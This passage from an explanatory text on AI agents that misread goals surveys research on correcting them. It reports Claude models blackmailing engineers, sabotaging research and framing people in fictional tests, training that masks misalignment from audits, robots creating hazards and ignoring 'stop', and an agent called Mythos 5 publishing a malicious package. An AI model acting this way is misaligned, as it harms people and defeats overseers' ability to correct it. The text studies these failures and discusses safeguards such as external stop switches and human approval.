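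Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, so *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates them from existing recordings. If a recording shows a robot driving straight down a walkway, a vision-language model uses the image to generate another instruction the robot could have followed, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with a simple command such as "turn right". A second policy, trained only on simple commands, then produces the movements for that command. As a result, the same view appears in training with several instructions that call for different actions.

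In the notation used earlier, with c for the simple command, Glossop and colleagues show that

I(ℓ; a | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

The first term on the right is large if many different commands go with the same view, and the second is small if the instruction determines which command is right. With four equally common commands and clear instructions, the bound is 2 bits. The bound was zero in the ten-scene example, where each scene always came with the same instruction. A policy trained on the new data can no longer perform perfectly while ignoring language.

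On 27 navigation instructions, the extra data raised success by 27 percentage points, roughly doubling it. Success at handling objects also doubled when the robot had other objects to choose from, and hardly changed when it didn't. We would expect this if the gain came from the robot relying more on the instruction.

Human judges found only about 70% of the generated instructions accurate, and the most common mistake was in how the movement related to the surroundings. A robot could learn new misreadings from these errors, although the data clearly helped overall. In one set of tasks, the improved robot's success rate fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of it, often because it avoided the person and then didn't return to its task.

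### Correcting a goal that is not an input

An operator can't reword a hidden objective, but can retrain the agent or let it get help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried letting an agent get help on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had learned to run to the end of the level. Whenever it was unsure what to do, it asked a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, to choose its next action.

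Help always improved the results, but the agent mostly asked for it after reaching the far wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The controller given the screen image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given only the first agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was present, and tended to ask near ledges. The researchers conclude that the first agent didn't represent the coin at all.

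π0.5 was easier to help in this respect. It could already find the moved milk in the image, so a correction could build on that ability. But the BBQ sauce shows that an agent with a stated goal can lack the needed connection too. And a hidden objective isn't always hard to remove once developers know what it is, as Langosco and colleagues found when they moved the coin in a few training levels.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how retraining can mislead developers about whether they have fixed the problem. Anthropic had found that, in tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes. The models had stated goals, but no instruction told them to do this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, but the rate of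 bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%.

However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misaligned behavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on a different dataset, in which the model advises users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the original test with about 1/28 as much text. It also led to better results on an audit, probably because the model learned principles that apply in more situations.

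Training on particular cases left much of the general fault in place both here and in Hou and Zhao's experiment, but a developer can notice a failed correction more easily when the goal is stated. After teaching a robot to fetch the milk, a tester can ask for the ketchup and see at once whether the lesson carried over. After Claude has trained on fictional blackmail scenarios, a tester can learn little from those scenarios about the rest of its behavior, and someone has to design a different audit. These experiments don't show that a stated goal makes the underlying fault easier to remove.

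### Saying "stop" and pressing a button

A typed correction is another instruction, and the policy interprets it with the same goal-to-behavior mapping. If that mapping ignores the instruction, so that m(s, g) = u(s) for every g, then it also ignores "stop" and "no, the other one". This is why the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the policies that Jang and colleagues tested, although they tried only that one phrasing. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) similarly found that VLAs often kept pursuing the original goal after the task stopped making sense, for example because the scene contradicted the instruction. Telling them to check the task first didn't reliably help.

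A second instruction is a weaker safeguard when the fault that caused the first misreading also affects the correction. Suppose an agent misreads 5% of instructions. If its errors were independent, it would misread both an instruction and the correction only 0.25% of the time. But if 80% of its errors come from a fault that also makes it misread the correction, then after a misreading the correction fails with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81. About 4% of requests would then still go wrong after the operator tried to correct them.

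Verbal corrections often work, especially with language models, as the operator's note did with Claude Opus 4.7. But even when a model understands a correction, its effect can fade, as happened with the reminder to Mythos 5.

A switch that cuts power to a robot's motors works regardless of how the policy interprets its instructions. For a software agent, the equivalent is to revoke its passwords or disconnect it from the network. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the arm moved a few millimeters at most when a program outside the policy sent the command to hold still. When they trained the policy itself to hold still, it did so reliably in only one of three training runs.

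The program still relied on the policy's planned movements to decide when to hold. A person with a stop button doesn't rely on the policy in this way, provided the agent can't interfere with the button. But the button can only stop the robot, so the operator has to give the robot another instruction to get the milk.

### Actions that can't be undone

Some mistakes can't be undone by the time someone sees them. *OGAM* (2026) tested OpenVLA on 87 generated instructions, and the robot completed none of the 24 that were judged feasible. In 43 of the 87 episodes it carried out or attempted a task from its training instead, and in 13 it created a hazard that nobody had asked for. It tipped over a wine bottle, dropped a bowl from a height, and left a stove on after being told to "put the rack in the stove". Someone watching could turn off the stove, but couldn't undo the damage if the bowl broke.

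Software agents can do lasting damage faster than people can correct them. Mythos 5 published a malicious package, and 15 outside systems had installed it by the time anyone could have corrected the agent. Deleting the package would not have undone those installations.

Changing an agent's stated goal is useful only if the agent can still achieve the new one. In the game with the sword and shield, an agent that has picked up the sword cannot return to a state in which it has only the shield, whatever instruction it receives. Similarly, a robot that has cracked the last egg cannot save it for tomorrow, however well it understands the request.

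A target evaluator might help by estimating, before the agent acts, which goals an action would make unreachable. Zhao and colleagues didn't use their evaluator this way, and the evaluator would have to be accurate about situations the agent had never been in.

The agent could also ask before acting. The loss from an irreversible action may be so large that asking is worthwhile even at 99.9% confidence. But an agent that is completely sure of a wrong reading will still not ask. For actions such as deleting files, sending money or turning on a stove, it is safer for a program outside the policy to always require a person's approval.
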